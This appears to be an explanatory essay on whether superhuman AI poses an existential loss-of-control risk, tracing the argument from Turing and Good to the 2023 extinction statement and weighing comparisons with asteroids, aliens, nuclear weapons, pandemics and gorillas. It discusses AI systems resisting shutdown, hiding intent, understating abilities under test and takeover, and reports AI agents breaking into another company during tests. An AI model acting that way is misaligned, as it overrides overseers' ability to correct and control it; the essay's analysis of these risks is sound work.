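# Should advanced AI be treated as a control problem as urgent as other threats to human survival?

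## What the claim says and where it came from

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit for research and advocacy, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI). It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement is the best-known short form of a larger claim that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, and that this danger should be treated as urgently as any other threat to human survival.

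The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reported more than 350 signatories.

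David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a long letter, to draw wider agreement. As HOLO recounts, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign. It also doesn't mention loss of control. "Extinction from AI" covers a machine that escapes its makers' control as well as a terrorist who uses a machine that works as intended to design a virus. The signatures are good evidence that many informed people wanted AI on the same list as nuclear war, but they reveal little about how large those people thought the danger was or which danger they had in mind.

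### The terms

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers call it superintelligence, though some define that word more strictly. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level, and distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive work about as well as humans.

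The control problem is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than their makers do what people want and can be corrected when they don't. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and a system without it is misaligned. Control and alignment are related but separable. People could in principle live safely with a misaligned system if they could watch it and stop it in time, and they would rarely need to stop a perfectly aligned one.

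Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) uses almost the same definition, which covers one system or many, and accident or intent. It said in July 2026 that evidence is growing for the abilities that loss of control would require, but that current systems still cannot cause it. That judgement came from an international assessment of February 2026, which predates the incidents of the following summer. According to Computer Weekly, the same assessment found too little evidence to determine when or how AI systems would become able to cause loss of control.

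*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) disputes this usage. It argues that most writers on the subject warn about losing control without first establishing what control is, and it defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI disrupts it, even if no machine gains control of anything. This can happen with AI far less capable than superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think the potential for it has existed for a long time. They are probably right that the term lumps together several different losses. But their broad definition makes "loss of control" common and often recoverable, whereas the comparison with nuclear war depends on the narrow sense, in which people cannot get control back.

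An existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. An external threat is a danger that people did not make, such as an asteroid or an alien invasion. Superhuman AI would not be an external threat, because people would have to build it and could choose not to.

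### Misuse is a different danger

Deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, differs from loss of control, in which harm can occur without anyone intending it. Technical assessments treat the two separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Public warnings often combine them. In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, then went straight on to the threat that future AI systems could pose to human existence.

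The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because the remedies differ. To guard against biological misuse, Casper and colleagues want suppliers around the world to screen commercial DNA orders, and developers to filter weapons-related material out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may understate its abilities. An AI system that always obeyed its user would solve the control problem for that user, but it would not stop the user from using it to poison people. Evidence for the two risks also has to be kept separate. A rise in cybercrime committed with AI shows that misuse is growing, but it shows very little about whether developers can keep control of their own systems.

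Some cases combine misuse with loss of control. For example, someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system and then be unable to recall it. Casper and colleagues also describe a route to loss of control that requires neither a malicious person nor a sudden escape, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### Five propositions in one claim

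The larger claim joins five propositions, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others:

- Superhuman AI is possible.
- Such a system could escape human control.
- The result could be existential, as opposed to costly and recoverable.
- It may come soon.
- Work done now would reduce the danger.

Critics dispute different parts of the claim. Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist, doubts that AI would escape human control, because he argues that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation unless somebody programmed it into them. Some researchers dismissed the danger as science fiction in May 2023 because they were confident that AGI was far off, which leaves open what would happen when it arrived. Someone could also consistently accept the whole danger but doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for machines whose design nobody yet knows.

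Possibility, escape and an existential result are successive steps, so their probabilities multiply, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives each step 80% arrives at about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), while someone who gives each 30% arrives at 2.7%. Their estimates differ by a factor of less than three at each step but by a factor of 19 at the end, which is one reason why intelligent people can follow the same argument and reach such different conclusions. A known weakness of the method is that an author can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps, or by leaving out other ways it could happen.

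The urgency of a danger depends partly on when it will arrive and how useful early work would be. The comparison that matters is between the time left and the time needed to prepare. A danger forty years away is urgent if the defence takes fifty years to build, while one ten years away can wait a little if the defence takes two.

### Four meanings of "on a par"

Someone who puts AI on a par with nuclear war may be comparing severity (how bad the event would be), probability (how likely it is), expected loss (the probability multiplied by the harm) or priority (how much attention and money it should get). Two hazards can rank differently depending on which of these is used. Suppose that Hazard A has a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of killing all 8 billion people, and Hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 80 million. Suppose also that a given budget would halve the probability of A but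 cut the probability of B by only one hundredth.

| Reading | Hazard A | Hazard B | On a par? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (deaths if it happens) | 8 billion | 80 million | No, A is 100 times worse |
| Probability this century | 0.1% | 10% | No, B is 100 times likelier |
| Expected loss (deaths) | 8 million | 8 million | Yes |
| Priority (expected deaths that the budget prevents) | 4 million | 80,000 | No, A comes first by a factor of 50 |

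The table counts only people alive today. If we also count the generations that would never be born after an extinction, the expected loss from A is far larger than the loss from B, and the one "yes" disappears. The probability row is also harder to fill in for superhuman AI than for wars and epidemics, because analysts have no base rate for it, meaning a figure for how often such events have happened.

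The Center for AI Safety made two different kinds of claim on the day it published the statement. The statement is about priority, but the headline of the press release described a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers would take as a claim about severity or probability. Further down, Hendrycks returned to priority, calling for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. A person can consistently endorse the statement and reject the headline.

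### The early history

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other calculating machine, given the right program, so if a brain is a sort of machine, a computer can imitate a brain. He guessed this would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the program. He said a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger within a thousand years if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

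The harm Turing describes in that talk is mostly to human pride. He went further in another 1951 text, writing that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, cites this warning and complains that many of today's researchers downplay the concern.

By the end of the 1950s, the discussion included human extinction. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the resulting "explosion" could lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

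Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, in effect answered Turing's remark about the power supply. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* argued that an off switch helps only a person who knows in time when to use it. Machines act faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His evidence was modest, but programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a bottle factory that ran for maximum output until unsold bottles bankrupted the owner, and a war machine, trained on war games, that won on points at the cost of national survival.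 Both machines do exactly what their instructions specify, which is still the core of the alignment problem.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, one of the field's founding texts, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers quote that proviso as a warning. They less often quote the paper's opening, where Good argued for haste, declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

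The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these scattered remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligent system could outmanoeuvre humans whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its intent until nobody could stop it. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he had suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If so, human-level AI would give almost no useful warning, and people would have to prepare before it arrived. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, returned to Wiener's point about purposes. According to Chin and colleagues' summary of the book, Russell thinks the difficulty lies in making highly capable systems reliably act on human intentions, not in intelligence itself.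 Russell also compared the prospect of superhuman AI to a message from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival.

None of these authors had a superhuman system to examine. The argument is too old for AI companies to have invented it in 2023 to advertise their products, but its age has no bearing on whether it is sound.

The debate revived in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents (AI systems that act over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during tests, and that it had realised this only afterwards. Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the company, replied with details of the kind the 2023 statement had left out. He put the chance that AI systems "kill all humans" within ten years above 10%, but described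 the risk from existing models as low. He also said that Anthropic had no solution to the alignment problem for superintelligent AI and was not close to one. In the same month, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

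## Comparisons with an alien arrival and an approaching asteroid

Warnings about superhuman AI often compare it to a danger that anyone would prepare for. Two common comparisons are with the arrival of an alien civilisation and with an asteroid heading for Earth. Both are external threats, so nobody has a stake in defending them. This makes the comparisons persuasive, but it is also one of the ways in which AI least resembles these threats.

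### The alien message

In *Human Compatible*, Russell tells the story as an exchange of emails. As Time recounts it, a superior alien civilisation writes to humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The joke is about humanity's neglect of the warning. The message isn't hostile, and Russell doesn't need it to be, because the approach of anything far more capable than people would be reason enough to pay attention.

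The story is at least five years older than the book. In *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014) asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades. In their version, people answer for themselves: "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought that little serious research on the dangers of AI was being done outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four.

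The original comparison left open what the aliens would do on arrival. Stephen Hawking, who co-wrote it, had warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy humanity, as the astrophysicist Livio (2015) recalled in *Intelligent Machines*. Livio noted that Hawking's warnings about aliens and AI, taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines, which goes well beyond a request for more research. Geoffrey Hinton has since used a harsher version, in which people spot an invasion fleet through a telescope. This version assumes that the aliens are certain to arrive and are hostile, and critics dispute both assumptions in the case of AI.

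Russell's aliens also know when they will land, but nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson's critical review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's own guess that it would take about eighty years, which Russell called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. The aliens would therefore arrive decades before he expected superhuman AI. He became more pessimistic as AI advanced, and told Time in 2023 that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. But he was encouraged by the response to an open letter that March, in which more than 30,000 people called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

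### Two asteroids

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book, Russell used an asteroid to make a narrower point about timing. He supposed that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, fifty years after he was writing. He thought people would start a worldwide emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. This lead-time argument works against the view that a danger can be ignored merely because it is distant.

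Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked readers to imagine a large inbound asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that people would surely launch a mission to deflect it. Half of AI researchers had given AI at least the same chance in a recent survey, yet the most influential responses were "denial, mockery, and resignation". He took his title from the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but can't compete with celebrity gossip and lobbyists.

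Most of Tegmark's essay restates objections to AI risk as things a person might say about the asteroid. People who think superhuman AI is impossible become people who insist there is no asteroid. Those who stress AI's economic value become people who don't want the asteroid deflected because it is valuable, as happens in the film. Those who worry that a pause would help China become people who want to make the asteroid hit the United States first. The comparison works against some objections, since it would be silly to ignore an asteroid because climate change also matters. But an astronomer can show a doubter a photograph of an asteroid, whereas Tegmark's opponents question whether the AI danger exists, so calling them deniers assumes the answer.

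He also conceded that the film's scientists know how to save the world, whereas AI safety researchers had so far failed to develop a trustworthy plan and needed more time. The essay accompanied a request for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so that people could put safety standards in place. The 2014 article, which used the same kind of comparison, had asked for research.

### The argument from parity

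Each of these stories is an argument from parity: you would act in case A, AI matches case A in the respects that matter, so you should act on AI. Few people would reject the first premise, so the dispute is almost entirely about the second. The respects that matter differ between stories. The alien message depends on superior ability, Tegmark's asteroid on expert estimates of extinction, and Russell's on the time needed to prepare. Showing that AI differs from an asteroid in some other way, such as what it is made of, does not weaken the argument.

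In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, admired Russell's use of metaphor and explained why it works. When somebody offers a general reason not to worry, Russell finds a familiar case in which the same reason would be absurd. His asteroid example refutes the rule that distant dangers can wait, but it can't show that AI resembles an asteroid. Alexander thought Russell needed only the modest conclusion that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and maybe people should worry about that.

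Someone who wants more than that from the comparison has to match the cases feature by feature.

| Feature | Asteroid | Alien civilisation | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the danger | Nobody | The aliens | People, who build it |
| Whether it has goals | No | Presumably | Disputed |
| How anyone knows the probability | Calculation from its orbit | The aliens announce their arrival | Expert judgement |
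| Whether people can call it off | Only by deflecting it | Probably not | Yes, if enough of them agree not to build it |
| What people lose by stopping it | The cost of the mission | Whatever the aliens would have brought | The benefits of advanced AI |

AI could be a worse threat than an asteroid because it may have goals. An asteroid does not react to a spacecraft sent to push it aside, but a capable system with an objective might resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off. Russell compares switching off such a machine to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The asteroid comparison can't help predict whether AI systems will pursue objectives in this way, and the alien comparison assumes that they will.

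The alien story exaggerates in other ways. Aliens would arrive fully developed, having never dealt with people. Developers train AI systems on human writing, can test and change them before release, and see weaker versions before stronger ones. That should make AI easier to prepare for. The technologist Louis Rosenberg, however, argues in an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future that an intelligence that emerges on Earth is more dangerous than one that arrives from afar. One reason to agree is that a machine trained on everything people have written would understand human weaknesses from the start, while aliens would have to learn them. Familiarity helps both people and AI, and the comparison does not show which it would help more.

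### A real asteroid

At the end of December 2024, astronomers discovered a real counterpart to the approaching asteroid that Russell and Tegmark imagined. The asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It did not threaten human survival. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 metres, large enough to seriously damage a city. But the case shows how astronomers estimate an impact probability and how people act on it.

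Observers measure an asteroid's position against the background stars over many nights and fit an orbit to the measurements. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit equally well. A computer takes a large sample of these orbits and projects each one forward to the date of the possible impact. The impact probability is the share of sampled orbits that hit Earth. If 31 of every 1,000 hit, the probability is 3.1%.

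New measurements rule out some of the orbits, so the region where the asteroid might be on that date shrinks. The probability of a hit can rise as a result, even though the asteroid has not changed course. Suppose, to simplify, that the possible positions form a line 100 Earths long, that all are equally likely, and that Earth is on the line. The probability of a hit is then 1 in 100. If better data shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the probability is about 3%. If the next night's data rule out the part of the line where Earth is, the probability drops to zero. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained at the time that a rising figure was expected for this reason.

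The figures for 2024 YR4 followed that pattern closely. Most of those below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the *Final Notification* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers. The date of the 2.3% estimate and the figure for 17 February come from Sky at Night Magazine, and the last figure comes from The Weather Network's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 now poses no significant threat to Earth* (2025).

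| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |
| 26 February | 0.0011% |

The peak was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and it rested on 370 observations over 55 days. One night's data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile then halved it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. A lunar impact remained possible for longer. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reported that its probability had reached 4.3% by June 2025, and that two astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to look again in February 2026. By then the asteroid was about as bright as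 an almond would be at the distance of the Moon, but they found it, and their measurements showed that it would miss the Moon by 22,900 km. Farnocchia's paper adds that the same data rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

Of a hundred asteroids that each have a 3% chance of impact, about 97 should miss, and the way to find out which is to keep observing. A warning therefore isn't a false alarm just because the asteroid misses. Likewise, the fact that an AI catastrophe hasn't happened doesn't refute someone who gives it a 3% chance.

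### Thresholds and responses

Governments and astronomers had agreed beforehand that the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) would issue a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres had an impact probability above 1%. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs then passes the warning to all member states. IAWN also notifies the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, through which space agencies would consider a deflection. The asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the threshold on 27 January 2025, and IAWN sent the notice two days later. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), this was the first use of a procedure created more than a decade earlier. When the probability fell back below 1%, IAWN checked that it would stay there and told the same bodies that the matter was closed.

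Astronomers use a second measure, the Torino Scale, to tell the public how much attention an object deserves. It combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which merits astronomers' attention, then dropped to level 1, for routine discoveries, and finally to 0.

The response was fairly modest. According to Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero*, passing a 1% chance of impact prompted a greater effort to understand the asteroid and its path. It did not prompt a worldwide emergency project like the one in Russell's story. That difference was reasonable because Russell's asteroid was large and certain to hit, while this one was small and would probably miss. A 3% chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would have brought a very different reaction. Still, astronomers first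 respond to the probabilities they actually encounter by taking more measurements.

### Why AI has no impact probability

In Tegmark's analogy, half of astronomers give an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction and the other half give it less, yet nobody checks its orbit. By contrast, in February 2025 three centres, two in Europe and one in the United States, used shared observations to calculate the risk that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. On the day the estimates peaked, NASA's was 3.1% and ESA's was 2.8%. Five days later, all three centres gave 0.004%. If astronomers ever disagreed as widely as AI researchers do, people would conclude that they had not yet measured the asteroid's orbit properly.

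AI experts' views on the probability of doom, as collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), range from the 99.99% estimate of AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy to LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and that any figure is a wild guess. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said that a person with very little understanding of what is going on should answer 50 percent. That answer is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it does not measure the risk.

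These guesses about AI risk can't be turned into an impact probability today. Astronomers have an object to look at and laws of motion tested for centuries. They have also tracked many earlier asteroids until they could rule out an impact, so they can check how accurate their methods are. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, and no accepted theory predicts what one would do. An asteroid's path also doesn't depend on what people think of it, whereas a frightening estimate of AI risk might lead companies to take more care, which would make the estimate wrong.

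For the same reasons, AI has no equivalent of the 1% rule. Individual companies have set thresholds for what their models can do, such as help with a cyberattack, but these do not measure the chance of a catastrophe. A rule that governments should act when the probability of losing control passes 1% would currently be useless, because some experts think the probability passed 1% long ago and others think it never will.

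The lack of a reliable estimate of the risk from AI is a reason to distrust any particular figure, but a poor reason to wait. An official who put off a decision about the asteroid 2024 YR4 in early February 2025 could expect a much better estimate within weeks. Waiting offers no such prospect with AI, since years of further observation have not brought experts to agreement. The part of the asteroid system that could carry over to AI is the procedure of deciding in advance what evidence would count as a warning, who must hear about it, and what they will do first.

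### Calling it off, and racing to build it

The largest difference between AI and an asteroid is that people can choose not to build AI, which is technically much easier than deflecting an asteroid. NASA has tested deflection once, in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

Controlling AI may be harder politically than deflecting an asteroid, because companies can profit from advancing AI but not from bringing an asteroid closer. Hinton said in an interview with Fortune (2026) that a person with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "double down and just build a huge computer". Companies and countries also fear one another. Tegmark conceded that no player can pause alone, though he thought that the machine, rather than either side's government, would win a race to superintelligence. If one laboratory stops and its rivals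 go on, it may give up its share of the profits without making anyone safer. People therefore have the power to decline to build AI only collectively. By contrast, all countries would share an interest in deflecting an asteroid, although they might disagree about who should pay.

Stopping AI would also mean losing potential benefits beyond money. Hawking and colleagues thought that the end of war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list of what more intelligence might achieve, and Tegmark agreed that the upside could be huge if the machines were aligned. Deflecting an asteroid would involve no such loss. So even two equally probable and severe dangers could justify different responses if preventing one took only a space mission and preventing the other meant forgoing a generation of cures.

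Russell replies that if AI offered no benefits, nobody would develop it and there would be no danger to discuss, and that if people fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits either. He points to nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned several countries against the technology. From 1991 to 2010, the world added net nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. The example supports spending more on safety, which might even pay for itself. It gives less support to a long halt, because people already benefit from AI while the risks are unresolved, and a halt would delay further benefits whether or not the danger was real.

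### Overpopulation on Mars

Sceptics also use comparisons. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, joked about a decade ago that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His remark makes the danger seem remote and slightly ridiculous. Russell's asteroid of 2069 was part of his answer to the suggestion that the danger is remote. He replied to the suggestion that it is ridiculous by saying that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already devoting huge resources to more capable AI. He suggested a closer comparison, in which people start moving everyone to Mars without having thought about air, water or food.

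Russell had the stronger argument. The Mars comparison works only if nobody is working towards advanced AI, and many people were. By 2023 Ng was making a different objection. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers about the Center for AI Safety's statement, he wrote that he respected some of the signatories but didn't get it, and he called for a conversation about realistic risks. The asteroid comparison doesn't address this objection, because it assumes the danger is real and Ng was questioning that.

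### Making jet engines safe

LeCun's counter-comparison is more serious. In May 2024 a safety researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered on social media that this was like someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the control of aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that it would have been hard to make long-haul jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and that jets are now very safe because of decades of careful engineering rather than a magic recipe.

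This is also an argument from parity, and its conclusion is that safety will be developed as the machines are built. It includes a point missing from Russell's asteroid comparison, that early work helps only if the people doing it can guess roughly what the eventual machine will be like. Astronomers who find an asteroid fifty years ahead know what they have to move, so they can use that time. Engineers in 1925 could have spent a decade on the safety of giant propeller aircraft or airships and learned little of use for jets.

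Russell had answered a related argument in 2019, when the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with AI's risks. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason for those people to be quiet. He added that safety culture had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima. The reply shows that warnings are part of the engineering LeCun praises, but not that useful engineering can begin before the machine exists. On that point, LeCun's comparison with 1925 is weaker today because engineers now have capable AI agents to study, though not yet superhuman ones.

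The two men's underlying disagreement is about what happens after a failure. Aviation became safe partly because each crash killed at most some hundreds of people and left wreckage that investigators could use to improve the next design. If AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones, engineers can improve them similarly, and LeCun is right that no special urgency is needed. But if a system's first failure could leave nobody able to correct it, engineers might never get the chance to learn from it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports both views. OpenAI survived the failure and could study it, but realised what its agents had done only afterwards.

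## Comparisons with nuclear war, pandemics and a more intelligent species

People make nuclear weapons and can make viruses, so both are more like AI than an asteroid is. Writers on AI risk compare it to nuclear war to argue that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, and to a pandemic to argue that early action is worthwhile. They compare humans with gorillas to argue that a more intelligent species can take control without meaning any harm.

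### Nuclear weapons

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) called nuclear weapons the "obvious analogue" for AI and described how others had used the comparison. Elon Musk went further than the Center for AI Safety's statement by saying that AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. This model suits a technology that states might turn into a weapon. Sam Altman suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American power plants, and his model suits an industry that might have accidents.

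Countries raced to build nuclear weapons although none of them wanted a nuclear war. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. Arms-control agreements then helped cut that number to roughly 12,000. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Enemies did restrain themselves, though the success was partial, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. Hinton has argued that everyone would lose from an AI takeover, just as they would from a nuclear war.

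This argument for cooperation is incomplete, because a shared fear made nuclear agreements possible, and whether AI warrants similar fear is in dispute. Nobody had to persuade American or Soviet leaders that a nuclear war would destroy their own cities. A government that leads in AI, however, may expect to win by pressing on, and it will see a danger to itself only if it already believes that it could lose control of its systems.

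The two dangers also differ in how much people know about them. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and governments have tested more than 2,000 of them, so physicists can calculate what one bomb would do. They know less about a war fought with thousands. The fear that it would end civilisation depends partly on climate models of how much sunlight the smoke would block. So estimates of extinction from nuclear war also go beyond experience, but they start from a weapon that people have used.

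People can lose control of a nuclear warhead through accident or error, and they have come close. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But a warhead has no goals and doesn't resist being disarmed, so the nuclear comparison, like the asteroid one, can't help predict whether a capable AI system would resist correction.

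Nuclear material is also easier to count. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only large, expensive plants can produce these materials, and inspectors can weigh them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, because very few companies can make it. Inspectors could count chips, but a count doesn't show what the chips are computing, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same number. A trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it. A treaty on AI would therefore need inspection methods beyond those developed for nuclear treaties.

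### Pandemics

People who compare AI to a pandemic want governments to act while the problem still looks small and is easiest to stop. Suppose 100 people have a new infection and the total doubles every four days. After 20 days 3,200 people have caught it, which may not look like an emergency in a country of millions. After 40 days the total is 102,400, four times what it would have been if the government had stopped the spread on day 32. Those who make the comparison want governments to act on AI at the equivalent of day 20.

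Every new infection in an epidemic is a sick person, so growth in infections is growth in harm. Measurements of AI progress track ability instead, so a sceptic can accept all of them and still deny that the danger grows along with ability. The comparison with epidemics refutes the claim that AI can't matter soon because it has done little damage so far, but not the claim that more capable systems will also be easier to control.

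Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has compared AI to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it gets out. The comparison fits in one respect, because programs can copy themselves between computers, as worms have done since the 1980s. But a worm follows fixed instructions and a virus evades a vaccine only through chance mutations, so neither can plan. An AI system that could work out its developers' containment methods would be harder to control than a virus. Developers can, however, test and retrain a model before anyone uses it, which nobody could do with the virus that caused COVID-19.

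Health planners also have a base rate for pandemics. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 became a pandemic in 2020. Five in little more than a century suggests roughly one every twenty years. That rate is little help in predicting severity, since the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people and the 2009 one was fairly mild. Planners have no base rate for pandemics caused by a virus that somebody designed to kill, because none has happened. Superhuman AI is more like an engineered pandemic than like influenza, and analysts have no base rate for it either.

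Acting early can do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine apparently gave a small number of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. If the alarm about AI turned out to be false, society would lose far more from a long halt in development than from safety research. The arithmetic of doubling therefore supports the research much more clearly than the halt.

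### Gorillas and humans

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether humans could keep their autonomy alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. People have mostly harmed gorillas while seeking other things, such as timber, farmland or meat. This partly answers Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, because people took control of gorillas' future without particularly wishing to dominate them.

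The comparison also shows that losing control does not necessarily mean extinction. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people chose to protect them. Living permanently under the protection of machines would still be an existential catastrophe, but many people would think it far better than dying.

The main weakness of the comparison is that gorillas did not design, train or test humans. Natural selection did not shape the human mind to suit gorillas, whereas developers choose the material from which an AI system learns, reward the behaviour they want and discard versions they dislike. The breeding of dogs from wolves is a closer match in that respect, and it turned out well for the breeders, but dogs are less intelligent than their breeders. No creature has ever made something more intelligent than itself, so neither case shows what happens when one does.

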